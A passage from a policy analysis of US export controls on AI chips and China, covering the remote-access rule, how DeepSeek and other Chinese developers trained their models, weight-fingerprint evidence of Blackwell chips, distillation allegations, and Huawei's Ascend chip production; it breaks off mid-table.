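A broader dispute is whether Congress gave BIS power over computing services at all. The Export Control Reform Act covers exports, re-exports and transfers of items. BIS has a strong case for controlling new shipments, because it has long restricted goods according to what the recipient will do with them, as it did in its 2022 controls on Chinese supercomputers. It also has a reasonable case when a data centre takes on Chinese customers, because the EAR's definition of a transfer within a country includes a change in how someone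 uses the item.

The rule is weakest against a data centre that has served a Chinese company ever since its chips arrived, with no recent shipments and no change in use. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition the operator would break by continuing after the 90 days. BIS could still rely on its reading of the 2023 rule, but only where the Chinese company uses more than half the computing power.

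Few operators are likely to test this in court, because those that carry on without a licence risk "future export restrictions" under the rule. A data centre that cannot buy Nvidia's next generation of chips will soon struggle to find customers from any country.

### The first effects

Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, cancelled its Indonesian lease within days. The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026) reports that the company had agreed to pay about half of the $150 million in advance, compared with a typical 15%, and expected to start using the B300s as early as 2027. Those terms strongly suggest that Moonshot lacked good alternatives. It also suspended talks on other deals, according to Korea JoongAng Daily.

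Tencent told investors on 18 November that the rule would probably slow the development of its next model. Its president, Martin Lau, called the restrictions "unfortunate" and said they would speed up the development of Chinese chips in the long run. But the company expected little harm to its cloud revenue. Its chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, said the cloud business mostly does inference and that Tencent's models could run on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips (*Tencent says new US chip curbs won't hurt cloud revenue*, The Straits Times). *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026) describes Alibaba as making a similar bet on domestic chips for its cloud business.

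Lau's admission about training deserves some weight, because companies rarely volunteer bad news about their next product on an earnings call. Mitchell's reassurance about revenue is weaker evidence, since shares in Chinese cloud companies had fallen the day before.

A unit of the Dubai company Damac withdrew from a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia and gave up its deposit one day after the rule took effect and four days after announcing the deal. Mint's source said Damac provides infrastructure for Alibaba's Nvidia computing. Damac did not explain the decision, so the timing is the main evidence that the rule caused it.

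China's foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and promised unspecified measures to protect the country's interests. Malaysia had moved closer to the US position shortly before the announcement, when its trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Malaysia could lose a lot in a dispute with either country, because it needs American chips for its data centres and has relied on Chinese customers to pay for them.

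The Chinese customers will be hard to replace. James Chai, a researcher in Singapore, told Mint that only American companies could match their demand. Aolani wants American companies to make up at least 70% of its customers by mid-2027, and people in the industry expect some operators to cut prices. If American developers take over the capacity, the rule will increase their computing power as well as reduce China's.

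Operators in the region expect licences to be hard to get, although BIS has promised to consider each case. BIS is also adding export control officers in Malaysia and Thailand. An officer can count the chips in a building, but finding out who uses them means checking contracts, payments and network records, which takes longer and depends more on the operator's honesty.

Some in the industry expect smaller operators with only Chinese customers to find it more profitable to disappear and smuggle their chips into China, where American inspectors could not inspect them.

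## How were the leading Chinese models trained?

Chinese developers have trained most of their leading models on Nvidia chips, using methods that get more out of each chip. DeepSeek described its methods for its V3 model in unusual detail. For several models released in 2026, the published weights are the best public evidence of the hardware used, and they suggest it was Blackwell chips, which the US government does not let Nvidia sell to China.

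### What DeepSeek-V3 cost

DeepSeek trained V3, the model on which it built R1, with 2,048 H800s, the version of the H100 whose links Nvidia had slowed to comply with the 2022 rule. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists the computing time and prices it at an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour:

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
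| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek spent far more than $5.6 million to develop V3. The company said at the time that this figure excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries and the chips themselves, which would have cost about $72 million at $35,000 each, the price Earthmade's customer paid for H100s. The figure apparently also excludes the cost of training the R1-series model that DeepSeek used in V3's post-training.

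The numbers for the run itself are plausible. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so by the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, its main training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Over 2.664 million chip-hours, that is about 35% of the chips' peak 16-bit speed, an ordinary rate for a large run. DeepSeek didn't need any hidden chips to train V3 in the time it reported, though it may have had some for experiments.

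*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that V3's training run lasted 56 days, on about an eighth as many chips as Meta used for Llama 3 405B. Most of that difference comes from the models' designs, since Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, about eleven times as many as V3 uses.

### Mixture of experts

V3 has 671 billion parameters in total, but it is a mixture of experts, which means that most of them sit idle for any given token. Each of its expert layers contains 256 small networks, called experts, and handles a token in three steps:

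1. A router gives every expert a score for how well it suits the token.
2. The router picks eight experts with high scores.
3. Those eight process the token, along with one shared expert that sees every token, and the layer adds their results together.

A model that used all 671 billion parameters every time would need 18 times as many operations. It would probably also be a better model, so the real saving is large but less than 18-fold.

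The design has two drawbacks. All the parameters have to stay in memory, because any of them might be needed for the next token. At one byte each, they take up 671 gigabytes, more than the 640 gigabytes in a server with eight H800s. The router can also start to pick the same few experts repeatedly, which overloads some chips and leaves others idle. After each training step, DeepSeek therefore makes the router slightly less likely to pick overloaded experts and slightly more likely to pick underused ones.

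A mixture of experts also needs a lot of communication between chips. DeepSeek spread V3's experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so most tokens had to travel to other chips and back at every expert layer. DeepSeek found that this took about as long as the calculations, so if the chips had done one after the other, they would have spent about half their time waiting.

### Working around slow links

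DeepSeek dealt with the waiting in two ways. The first was to send each token to at most four servers. A chip could send about 160 gigabytes a second to other chips in its server, but only 50 to chips in other servers. (The H800's official figure of 400 counts both directions, and links rarely reach their rated speed.) Without the limit, a token whose eight experts sat in eight different servers would have to cross the slow links up to eight times. With it, the token crossed a slow link once per server, and the faster links inside that server then passed it to the right chips.

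The second was to keep the chips calculating while data moved between them. DeepSeek divided the model's layers among 16 groups of chips, like stations on an assembly line. Its scheduling method, DualPipe, feeds batches of text into the line from both ends, so each chip has two batches to work on. While the tokens of one batch travel to their experts, the chip calculates with the other. DeepSeek reserved 20 of the H800's 132 processor units (about 15%) for moving data and wrote some of the code in PTX, a low-level language for Nvidia chips.

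The export controls explain only part of this, though reports about V3 often treat all of it as a way around them. The worst bottleneck was between servers, where each chip had 50 gigabytes a second, a normal speed for H100s too. Nvidia had slowed the H800's links inside the server, which matter most when several chips share each multiplication, a technique called tensor parallelism. DeepSeek saved enough memory elsewhere to train V3 without tensor parallelism, which its report calls "costly". H800 buyers had more reason to avoid it than H100 buyers because their links inside the server were slower.

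### Smaller numbers and a smaller cache

Developers commonly train models with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for most of V3's multiplications. These take up half the memory, and an H800 can process them twice as fast.

Eight bits can represent only 256 different values. Software scales each group of numbers so that the largest one fits. If one number is a million times larger than the others, the others round to zero. DeepSeek scaled small groups separately, so an extreme value could reduce precision only within its own group. Each group was either 128 intermediate results or a block of 128 by 128 parameters.

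The H800 also adds up 8-bit products imprecisely. In DeepSeek's test with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2%. DeepSeek fixed this by moving the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products. It also kept the most sensitive parts of the model at 16 or 32 bits. In trials on smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of a 16-bit version's. The doubling of speed is theoretical, though. The whole run averaged about 35% of the 16-bit peak, so communication and other overheads probably used up much of the gain.

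Another method, multi-head latent attention, shrinks the KV cache, the store of intermediate results for earlier tokens. V3 saves one short, compressed set of numbers for each token and reconstructs the rest when needed. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) puts the reduction at up to 93.3%, enough to cut a 15-gigabyte cache to about one gigabyte. The smaller cache mostly helps with inference, including generating the many attempts used in reinforcement learning.

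### From V3 to V4

In April 2026 DeepSeek released two successors with a new design, V4-Flash and V4-Pro. According to its report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), both are mixtures of experts:

| Model | Total parameters | Used per token | Training tokens | Operations in main training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
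| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

The last column uses the same rule of thumb and excludes post-training. V4-Flash took about a quarter less computing than V3. Yet its base model beat the base model of V3.2, an updated V3, on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's internal tests. Even V4-Pro needed only about a tenth of the computing of a 10²⁶-operation run.

V4 also needs less computation and memory to handle long texts. Some of its layers merge the cache entries of neighbouring tokens and then use only the most relevant merged entries. Other layers merge many more tokens into each entry and use all the entries. With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% as many operations per new token as V3.2 and a cache 10% as large. DeepSeek also saves memory by storing most of the experts' parameters as 4-bit numbers.

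DeepSeek dropped the four-server limit in V4 and says it redesigned how it divides the work among chips. One possible reason is better hardware, since Nvidia sells Blackwell chips in racks of 72 with fast links between all of them.

### Did scarcity produce these methods?

Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) argues that a shortage of chips probably drove many of the Chinese innovations. A company with 2,048 slowed-down chips has a clear reason to write low-level code by hand, where a richer competitor might just buy more hardware.

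But companies with plenty of chips developed or adopted many of the same methods, since efficiency also lowers their electricity bills. DeepSeek's report cites earlier work on mixtures of experts, including Google's from 2017 and 2021. Meta's Llama 4 and the open-weight models OpenAI released in August 2025 are also mixtures of experts, and OpenAI stored most of the parameters in its models at about four bits each. Nvidia built 8-bit arithmetic into the H100 for customers who faced no restrictions.

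Chip scarcity probably made DeepSeek push these methods earlier and harder than it otherwise would have, but it is a weaker explanation for why the methods exist. DeepSeek published them, so an American developer with ten times as many chips can use them too.

### Fingerprints in the weights

On 12 November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published evidence that four Chinese developers had used Blackwell chips. His study, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, relies only on model weights that anyone can download.

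Before training starts, software fills the model with random-looking numbers, which a generator calculates from a starting number called a seed. The same seed always gives the same sequences. The chip splits this job among many threads that run in parallel. Each thread produces its own sequence, and the threads take turns filling positions in the model.

Suppose thread A produces A1, A2 and so on, thread B produces B1, B2, and so on. The number of threads then determines where each value lands:

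| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three threads | A1 | B1 | C1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | A3 | B3 |
| Four threads | A1 | B1 | C1 | D1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | D2 |

A2 lands in position 4 with three threads and in position 5 with four, so someone who knows the sequences can work out the number of threads from the positions.

A real chip's thread count depends on how many processor units it has. Each unit runs 2,048 threads, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*. Hopper chips such as the H100 have 132 units, so they run 270,336 threads. The B200 and B300 have 148 units, and the GB200 and GB300, which are Blackwell chips paired with an Nvidia processor, have 152.

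Training changes most of the starting values, but some survive. For example, some tokens in a model's vocabulary never appear in the training text, and training can leave their parameters untouched. DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and thread layout for ones that reproduced the surviving values.

| Developer | Last model before the switch, matching Hopper | First models matching Blackwell | Blackwell chips needed, best estimate |
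|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 (December 2024) | V4-Flash and V4-Pro (April 2026) | 1,000–1,500 and 2,000–2,500 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 2,000–3,000 |
| MiniMax | M2.7 (April 2026) | M3 (June 2026) | 500–600 |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) | Ling-3.1-flash (October 2026) | 1,100–1,650 |

The sixth match is Kimi K3.1-Pro, which has the same seed as K3 and may just be K3 with more post-training. One other Moonshot model, Kimi K2.7-Code, has Hopper-era weights except for a small part that matches the B200 or B300.

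DePue then ran the generator on real chips. A B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of V4-Flash's weights bit for bit. *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) reports that 16 of the other 24 were very similar and that training had partly changed the remaining eight. An H100 reproduced none of V4-Flash's rows, but it reproduced all 57,344 surviving values in V3, which the B300 could not. Kasanmascheff reports in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* that changing the seed by one broke the matches. A rented GB200 reproduced all 13 rows of Kimi K3 that DePue tested.

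The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. Chance is not a realistic explanation for the six models' matches either. DePue expected the best accidental match in a search that large to be about 8 standard deviations above random variation, but the best match for each of the six models was between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above it.

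### What the fingerprints leave open

AMD's MI300X could have left the same pattern. It has 304 processor units, and it reproduced the Blackwell layouts when DePue switched on only 148 or 152 of them. He could rule out AMD for V4-Flash, because Nvidia and AMD chips round some values differently. Of 377 such values, 363 matched Nvidia's version and none matched AMD's. He couldn't rule it out for the other five models, but a developer would have had to set up its AMD chips very unusually to produce the pattern. Whether the chips were Nvidia's or AMD's also matters little for the export controls, because they cover the MI300X too.

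A more serious limit is that the fingerprint shows only where a model started. Generating the initial random weights takes very little time compared with training, so a developer could do it on one Blackwell server and train on something else. Developers have no obvious reason to do this and normally start a model on the machines that will train it, but the weights can't rule it out.

DePue's estimates of chip numbers assume that the same type of chip did both jobs. He calculated the operations from each model's size and training data, then assumed 35% efficiency and, for most models, a run of two to three months. The same calculation gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for V3, and DeepSeek used 2,048. Still, his full range for Kimi K3 is 1,000 to 8,000 chips. Versions of the study also differ. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* notes that he revised it on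 12 November. Some press accounts give 4,500 chips for K3 and about 12,000 for the five runs, while the best estimates in the table total 6,600 to 9,250.

Clusters of this size are small compared with the flows of chips described earlier. The roughly 8,500 H100s that Earthmade allegedly smuggled would have about as much arithmetic power as 3,700 B200s, enough for any one of these final runs. But developers also need chips for failed experiments, reinforcement learning and serving customers, and DePue thinks they have probably spent billions of dollars on controlled hardware.

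The weights also don't show where the chips were, so a model trained on smuggled chips would look the same as one trained on chips rented abroad. In December 2025 The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* reported that DeepSeek was using several thousand Blackwells. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) summarises the alleged route: the chips were installed in data centres abroad, passed inspection there, and were then dismantled and shipped to China. A US official later told Reuters that they were believed to be in Inner Mongolia. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with GB300s and of using others in Thailand. Acquiring the servers would involve smuggling, while renting in Thailand was probably legal at the time.

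DePue published the study himself and used to work for one of DeepSeek's American competitors. He says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic checked the results, but he has not named them. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* reports that, as of 14 November, the public code covered five sets of weights, but not V4-Pro or Kimi K3.1-Pro, and no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips. Replication would not be hard, since the V4-Flash weights are public and anyone can rent a B300. For now, the study is the best public technical evidence that Chinese developers have used Blackwells, and it is strongest for V4-Flash.

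Developers may also learn to remove the evidence. Before V4 came out, the same US official expected DeepSeek to remove the traces of American chips, according to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*. If DeepSeek tried to do so, it missed these traces. DePue found no such pattern in the later V4.1-Flash, which could mean that DeepSeek removed it or used different software or chips.

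### Training on Huawei chips

Not every developer has moved to Blackwell. The newest models DePue could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all match Hopper. This is weak evidence about whether the developers obtained the chips legally, because the H100, which Nvidia could not sell to China, leaves the same fingerprint as the H800, which it could sell there until October 2023.

Some Chinese companies say they have trained models without Nvidia chips. Huawei reported in 2025 that it had trained a 718-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 of its own Ascend chips, at 30% efficiency. Zhipu said in January 2026 that it had trained GLM-Image, an image generator, entirely on Huawei hardware. The Hopper match doesn't contradict this, because it concerns Zhipu's language models. Meituan, a delivery company, says it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on "AI ASIC superpods", meaning large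 clusters of specialised AI chips. DePue found no Nvidia fingerprint in that model, which fits the claim but doesn't prove it.

DeepSeek struggled to switch from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's Ascends. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* translates reporting by the Chinese news site 36Kr that V4 was late partly because DeepSeek was moving its training software to Ascend. DeepSeek also had a "relatively serious" training failure in mid-2025. In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that Huawei had sent engineers to help, but that DeepSeek still could not complete a successful training run on Ascends.

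Switching to Huawei chips is difficult partly because of software. DeepSeek had tuned its code closely to Nvidia's chips, and PTX code does not run on Huawei's, so the work that made V3 cheap also made it harder to leave Nvidia. Training also requires more reliable chips than running a finished model does. The chips in a training run depend on each other's results, so a single faulty one can stop them all, whereas a fault while running a finished model interrupts only some users.

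AI Central's *The Middle Kingdom Moves* says that DeepSeek trained V4 on Huawei and Cambricon chips. This is probably wrong, at least for the whole training run. V4-Flash's starting values came from an Nvidia Blackwell chip, and ChinaTalk also concludes that V4 probably still relied on Nvidia. The confusion may come from DeepSeek's work to make V4 run on Huawei chips, which is easier than training it on them.

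Post-training seems to be a middle case. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes post-training the V4 models on a large Ascend system, adjusting all of their parameters. Post-training took less than 0.2% of V3's training chip-hours. That share has grown since, as developers have relied more on reinforcement learning, so Ascends could take over a useful part of the work before they can handle a full training run.

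### Distillation

In the simplest version of distillation, the developer sends a large number of questions to a stronger model, called the teacher, saves the answers, and trains its own model, the student, to predict those answers token by token. The student learns from worked solutions instead of finding them through trial and error, which can take a great deal of computing.

A developer that owns the teacher model can train the student on more than the teacher's text. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other subjects. It then had the student write its own answers, and compared the probabilities the student gave each possible next token with those the specialists gave. The student learns much more from each answer this way, but the method requires access to the teacher's internal calculations. Customers of American AI companies usually see only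 the text, and those companies often hide or summarise the model's reasoning.

The US accusations concern the simpler version. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI and Google have made similar complaints. According to ARY News' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, a US official said that DeepSeek's then-unreleased model had probably relied on distilling models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

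DeepSeek has denied part of this. During peer review of its R1 paper in 2025, it said R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying model could contain text written by other AI models. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* notes that the V4 paper describes distillation only from DeepSeek's own models and "unsurprisingly" does not confirm the suspicion about GPT or Claude.

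Outsiders can't check either side's claims. The American companies have the account records, but they compete with the companies they accuse, and a count of exchanges doesn't show what those companies did with the answers. Some of the traffic could have come from Chinese engineers using Claude to write code.

If the average exchange contained 2,000 tokens, distillation from 16 million exchanges could have supplied 32 billion tokens, or about 0.1% of the text in V4-Pro's main training. That is too little to replace the main training, where a model picks up most of its general knowledge, but it could replace much of the post-training. At Claude Opus 4.6's list price of $25 per million output tokens, it would have cost only about $800,000.

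DeepSeek's R1 paper shows how much an already capable model can gain from training on a stronger model's output. DeepSeek took an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters and trained it on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by R1. The resulting model solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. When DeepSeek instead trained the same Alibaba model at length with reinforcement learning, it solved only 47%.

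MiniMax's alleged 13 million exchanges are about 16 times as many examples as DeepSeek used in that experiment, while DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 are about a fifth as many. But in the experiment DeepSeek could train on R1's complete reasoning, and competition problems have short answers that are easy to check. Skill at long tasks, such as managing a software project, probably transfers less well. A model trained only to copy another is also unlikely to do much better than the original, so a developer that wants to overtake the American models still has to do its own reinforcement learning, with its own chips.

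## Can China make enough AI chips of its own?

China cannot yet make enough AI chips of its own. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's main problem is manufacturing. SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes its chips, cannot buy the best lithography machines, and Chinese memory companies have barely begun to make HBM.

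### How good are Huawei's chips?

Huawei calls its AI chips Ascend. The 910C was its best in 2025. The 950 followed in 2026. Its two versions use the same processor, but the 950PR has slower memory than the 950DT.

| Chip | TPP | Memory, gigabytes | Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | Power per chip in a full system, kilowatts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | about 12,500 | 128 | 3.2 | about 1.5 |
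| Ascend 950PR | 8,000 | 128 | 1.6 | – |
| Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 144 | 4.0 | – |
| H200 | 15,832 | 141 | 4.8 | about 1.3 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 288 | 8.0 | about 2 |

The 950DT has about half the H200's TPP and 15% of the B300's. Its memory bandwidth is closer, at 83% of the H200's and half of the B300's. The power figures include each chip's share of networking and other equipment. The figure for the 910C is based on a 2025 estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that a system of 384 chips draws about 560 kilowatts. To do the same amount of computation, a 910C needs roughly 50% more electricity than an H200 and three times as much as a B300.

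Real performance is lower than the TPP suggests. The 910C's TPP is about 79% of an H100's, but McGuire reports in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that DeepSeek's researchers got about 60% of an H100's performance from it.

Huawei makes up for weak chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 910Cs with optical cables, while Nvidia's standard rack joins 72 chips with copper. The Huawei system has a TPP of about 4.8 million, compared with 3.9 million for a rack of B300s, but it uses more than five times as many chips and about four times the power. China has plenty of electricity, so this approach makes more sense there than in a country short of power.

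The next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, links 8,192 chips and can do about as much arithmetic as 17 racks of B300s. According to IEEE ComSoc, Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, conceded that a single Ascend chip could not match Nvidia's but said the SuperPoDs would remain the world's most powerful "for years to come".

That claim depends on the network. In Nvidia's rack, all 72 chips can send data to each other at full speed at the same time. Huawei's 384-chip system can also do this, at less than half the speed per chip, but its 8,192-chip SuperPoD can't. In the SuperPoD, 64 chips share a rack, 16 racks form a pod and eight pods form the system. Data moving between pods shares connections that can become congested. This design suits a mixture-of-experts model if the software keeps most of the traffic between nearby chips. Epoch notes that Huawei hasn't published the measurements that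 would show how well the network works.

### Printing chips without extreme ultraviolet light

TSMC made Huawei's first Ascend chips until 2020, when the first Trump administration cut Huawei off. Huawei now depends on SMIC, which has to print advanced chips with older lithography machines.

Those machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and can print lines about 80 nanometres apart in one exposure. The finest layers of an advanced chip need lines 40 nanometres apart or less. SMIC can print every other line, etch the pattern into the wafer (the disc of silicon that holds many chips), and then print the missing lines in the gaps. The finest layers need more rounds of printing and etching. ASML's best machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, can print many of these layers in one exposure.

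This repeated patterning lowers the yield, the share of chips that work. If the second set of lines is a few nanometres out of place, some lines touch and others end up too far apart. Every round also adds coating, etching and cleaning steps, and each of these can leave a defect. If 30 extra rounds each ruined 1% of the chips still working, about 74% would survive. The extra rounds also take up machine time, so the same factory finishes fewer wafers.

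Large chips suffer most, because a bigger piece of silicon, or die, is more likely to contain a defect. A common approximation is:

yield = e^(−defects per square centimetre × die area in square centimetres)

Epoch gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with a 70% yield, which implies 0.26 defects per square centimetre. The table applies that rate to Huawei's AI chips, which contain two dies each.

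| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Area of each die, square millimetres | 665 | 400 |
| Dies on a 300-millimetre wafer | about 80 | about 143 |
| Yield | 18% | 35% |
| Working dies per wafer | 14 | 50 |
| Chips per wafer | 7 | 25 |
| Total TPP per wafer | about 90,000 | about 200,000 |

McGuire takes the 950's lower TPP as a possible sign that SMIC is struggling to make good chips for Huawei. The calculation supports him on the difficulty of making large dies, but a weaker chip could still be a good decision, because at this defect rate SMIC gets more than twice as much computing power from a wafer of 950s as from a wafer of 910Cs.

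SMIC's latest process, N+3, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits 224 million. Epoch expects TSMC to keep roughly this twofold advantage through 2030, because it doesn't expect China to have its own extreme ultraviolet machines before then.

### Gaps in the tool controls

The controls on other chipmaking tools are looser. Since October 2022 BIS has restricted tools based on whether the factory makes advanced chips, but many machines can make both older and advanced chips. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that China can still import ASML's NXT:1980 scanners, even for some SMIC sites, and that these scanners are good enough to make chips in the 7-nanometre class.

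The United States also depends on Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies it usually exempts from its own tool rules. Those governments often match a new American control six months later or not at all, which gives Chinese factories time to stockpile. The MATCH Act, one of the bills before Congress, is aimed at this problem.

BIS has also tightened the rules for foreign companies' factories in China. On 31 December 2025, TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix lost their standing permission to bring American tools into their Chinese plants. BIS said it would license tools to keep the plants running, but not to expand or upgrade them. Chris Miller, a chip industry historian, warned that Chinese companies could take market share from the Korean ones if BIS did not also restrict Chinese memory makers, as Asia Financial's *US Ends Chip Waiver For TSMC To Supply Its Chinese Fabs* reports.

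### Memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the tightest bottleneck. BIS announced HBM controls on 2 December 2024 but didn't require full compliance until 31 December. Patel and colleagues calculate that Samsung sent China 7 million stacks in those four weeks. With earlier purchases, China had about 13 million, enough for 1.6 million Huawei 910Cs with eight stacks each. These shipments make BIS's argument that advance notice helps stockpilers look much stronger than it did in 2022.

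Some HBM arrived after the deadline. Patel and colleagues say distributors shipped non-functional chips packaged with HBM to China. This would have used the exemption for HBM already attached to a processor. CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026) cites a Reuters source who said Chinese companies were still getting HBM from all three big foreign makers through the grey market.

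Epoch estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. The last column converts Epoch's estimate for each chip type into H100 equivalents, counting a 910C as 0.79 H100s and a 950 as 0.51.

| Chip | Probable source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Chinese low-power memory, similar to a phone's | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
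| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Only 14% of the computing power comes from chips with Chinese HBM, compared with 43% from chips with foreign HBM. The rest comes from the 950PR, which Huawei seems to have designed to cope with the HBM shortage. Its slow memory makes it poor at generating long answers but reasonable at reading prompts.

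The main Chinese supplier is CXMT, which makes ordinary computer memory in large quantities. In 2025 Patel and colleagues expected it to make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026. Epoch assumes its HBM capacity will grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. But *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, so even Epoch's figure of 240,000 chips could be too high. As of September 2025, BIS had not put CXMT on the Entity List.

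Huawei says it has its own HBM but has not said who makes it. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) reports that Huawei will present a design with twice as many data connections in a given area as the HBM that Samsung and SK Hynix now mass-produce. According to the Russian technology site iXBT, Huawei makes the stack by bonding five whole wafers together. Bonding whole wafers allows very dense connections but prevents the manufacturer from leaving out bad dies. If 90% of the dies on each wafer worked, only 59% of the finished stacks would. A conference paper is also weak evidence of how many stacks Huawei can make.

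Prices are better evidence of the shortage. CNews reports that Chinese AI chips became 20–50% more expensive in about two months in the summer of 2026. A 950DT now costs more than 250,000 yuan, or about $37,000, while Epoch had assumed about $20,000. The new price is close to the $40,000 Epoch assumed for a B300, which has almost seven times the TPP, although a Chinese company would have to pay a smuggler's markup for the B300.

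### Packaging and software

Packaging joins the dies and HBM into a finished chip. China is relatively strong here because its companies have packaged chips for foreign customers for decades. The controls are also weaker. BIS restricts the tools that fill tiny vertical connections with metal, but not most of the machines that align and bond wafers. In the last quarter of 2025, China accounted for 45% of sales at Besi, a Dutch company that makes bonding machines, up from about 27% in the first half of the year.

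Huawei plans to use this strength to get around SMIC's limits. Its LogicFolding method stacks two layers of processor, which can nearly double the number of transistors in a given area without finer printing. Huawei has started with phone chips, which are small and run cool. A stack works only if both layers do. At the defect rate above, about half of the two-layer phone chips would work, compared with about 1% of stacks made from 800-square-millimetre dies. Epoch expects the first folded Ascend in 2030, two years after Nvidia is due to stack denser chips made by TSMC.

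US controls don't stop Huawei from writing software, but its software, CANN, is years behind Nvidia's. DeepSeek's failed attempt to train on Ascends shows how much this can matter. Running models on Huawei's chips is going better than training them. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that DeepSeek gave Huawei, but not Nvidia or AMD, early access to V4, and that Alibaba's and Tencent's clouds offered the model within hours of its release. The 950 can also run a style of program common on Nvidia's chips, which should make it easier to move code across. Each developer that moves finds faults for Huawei to fix, so CANN could improve faster than the hardware.

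### How many chips can China make?

If memory were unlimited, Huawei's annual output would be:

wafers per month × 12 × working dies per wafer ÷ 2 × packaging yield × H100-equivalents per chip

SMIC could make about 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, by Patel and colleagues' estimate. Suppose Huawei gets 20,000 of them for the 950, with 50 working dies on each wafer and a packaging yield of 80%:

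20,000 × 12 × 50 ÷ 2 × 0.8 × 0.51 = about 2.4 million H100-equivalents

This is almost three times Epoch's estimate, so SMIC's wafers would not be the limit. But SMIC's capacity is uncertain. Tom's Hardware describes a plan to increase 7- and 5-nanometre production fivefold to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a starting point of only 20,000. If Huawei got a third of those 20,000, its output would be about 800,000 H100-equivalents, and wafers would be nearly as scarce as memory.

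With Chinese HBM alone, the calculation is much shorter. Epoch's 240,000 chips need 960,000 stacks, four for each chip, and give about 120,000 H100-equivalents.

The table converts published estimates in the same way. Where an estimate gives only a chip count for 2025, the table treats every chip as a 910C, so the result is a maximum.

| Estimate | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June 2025 | up to 160,000 | – | – |
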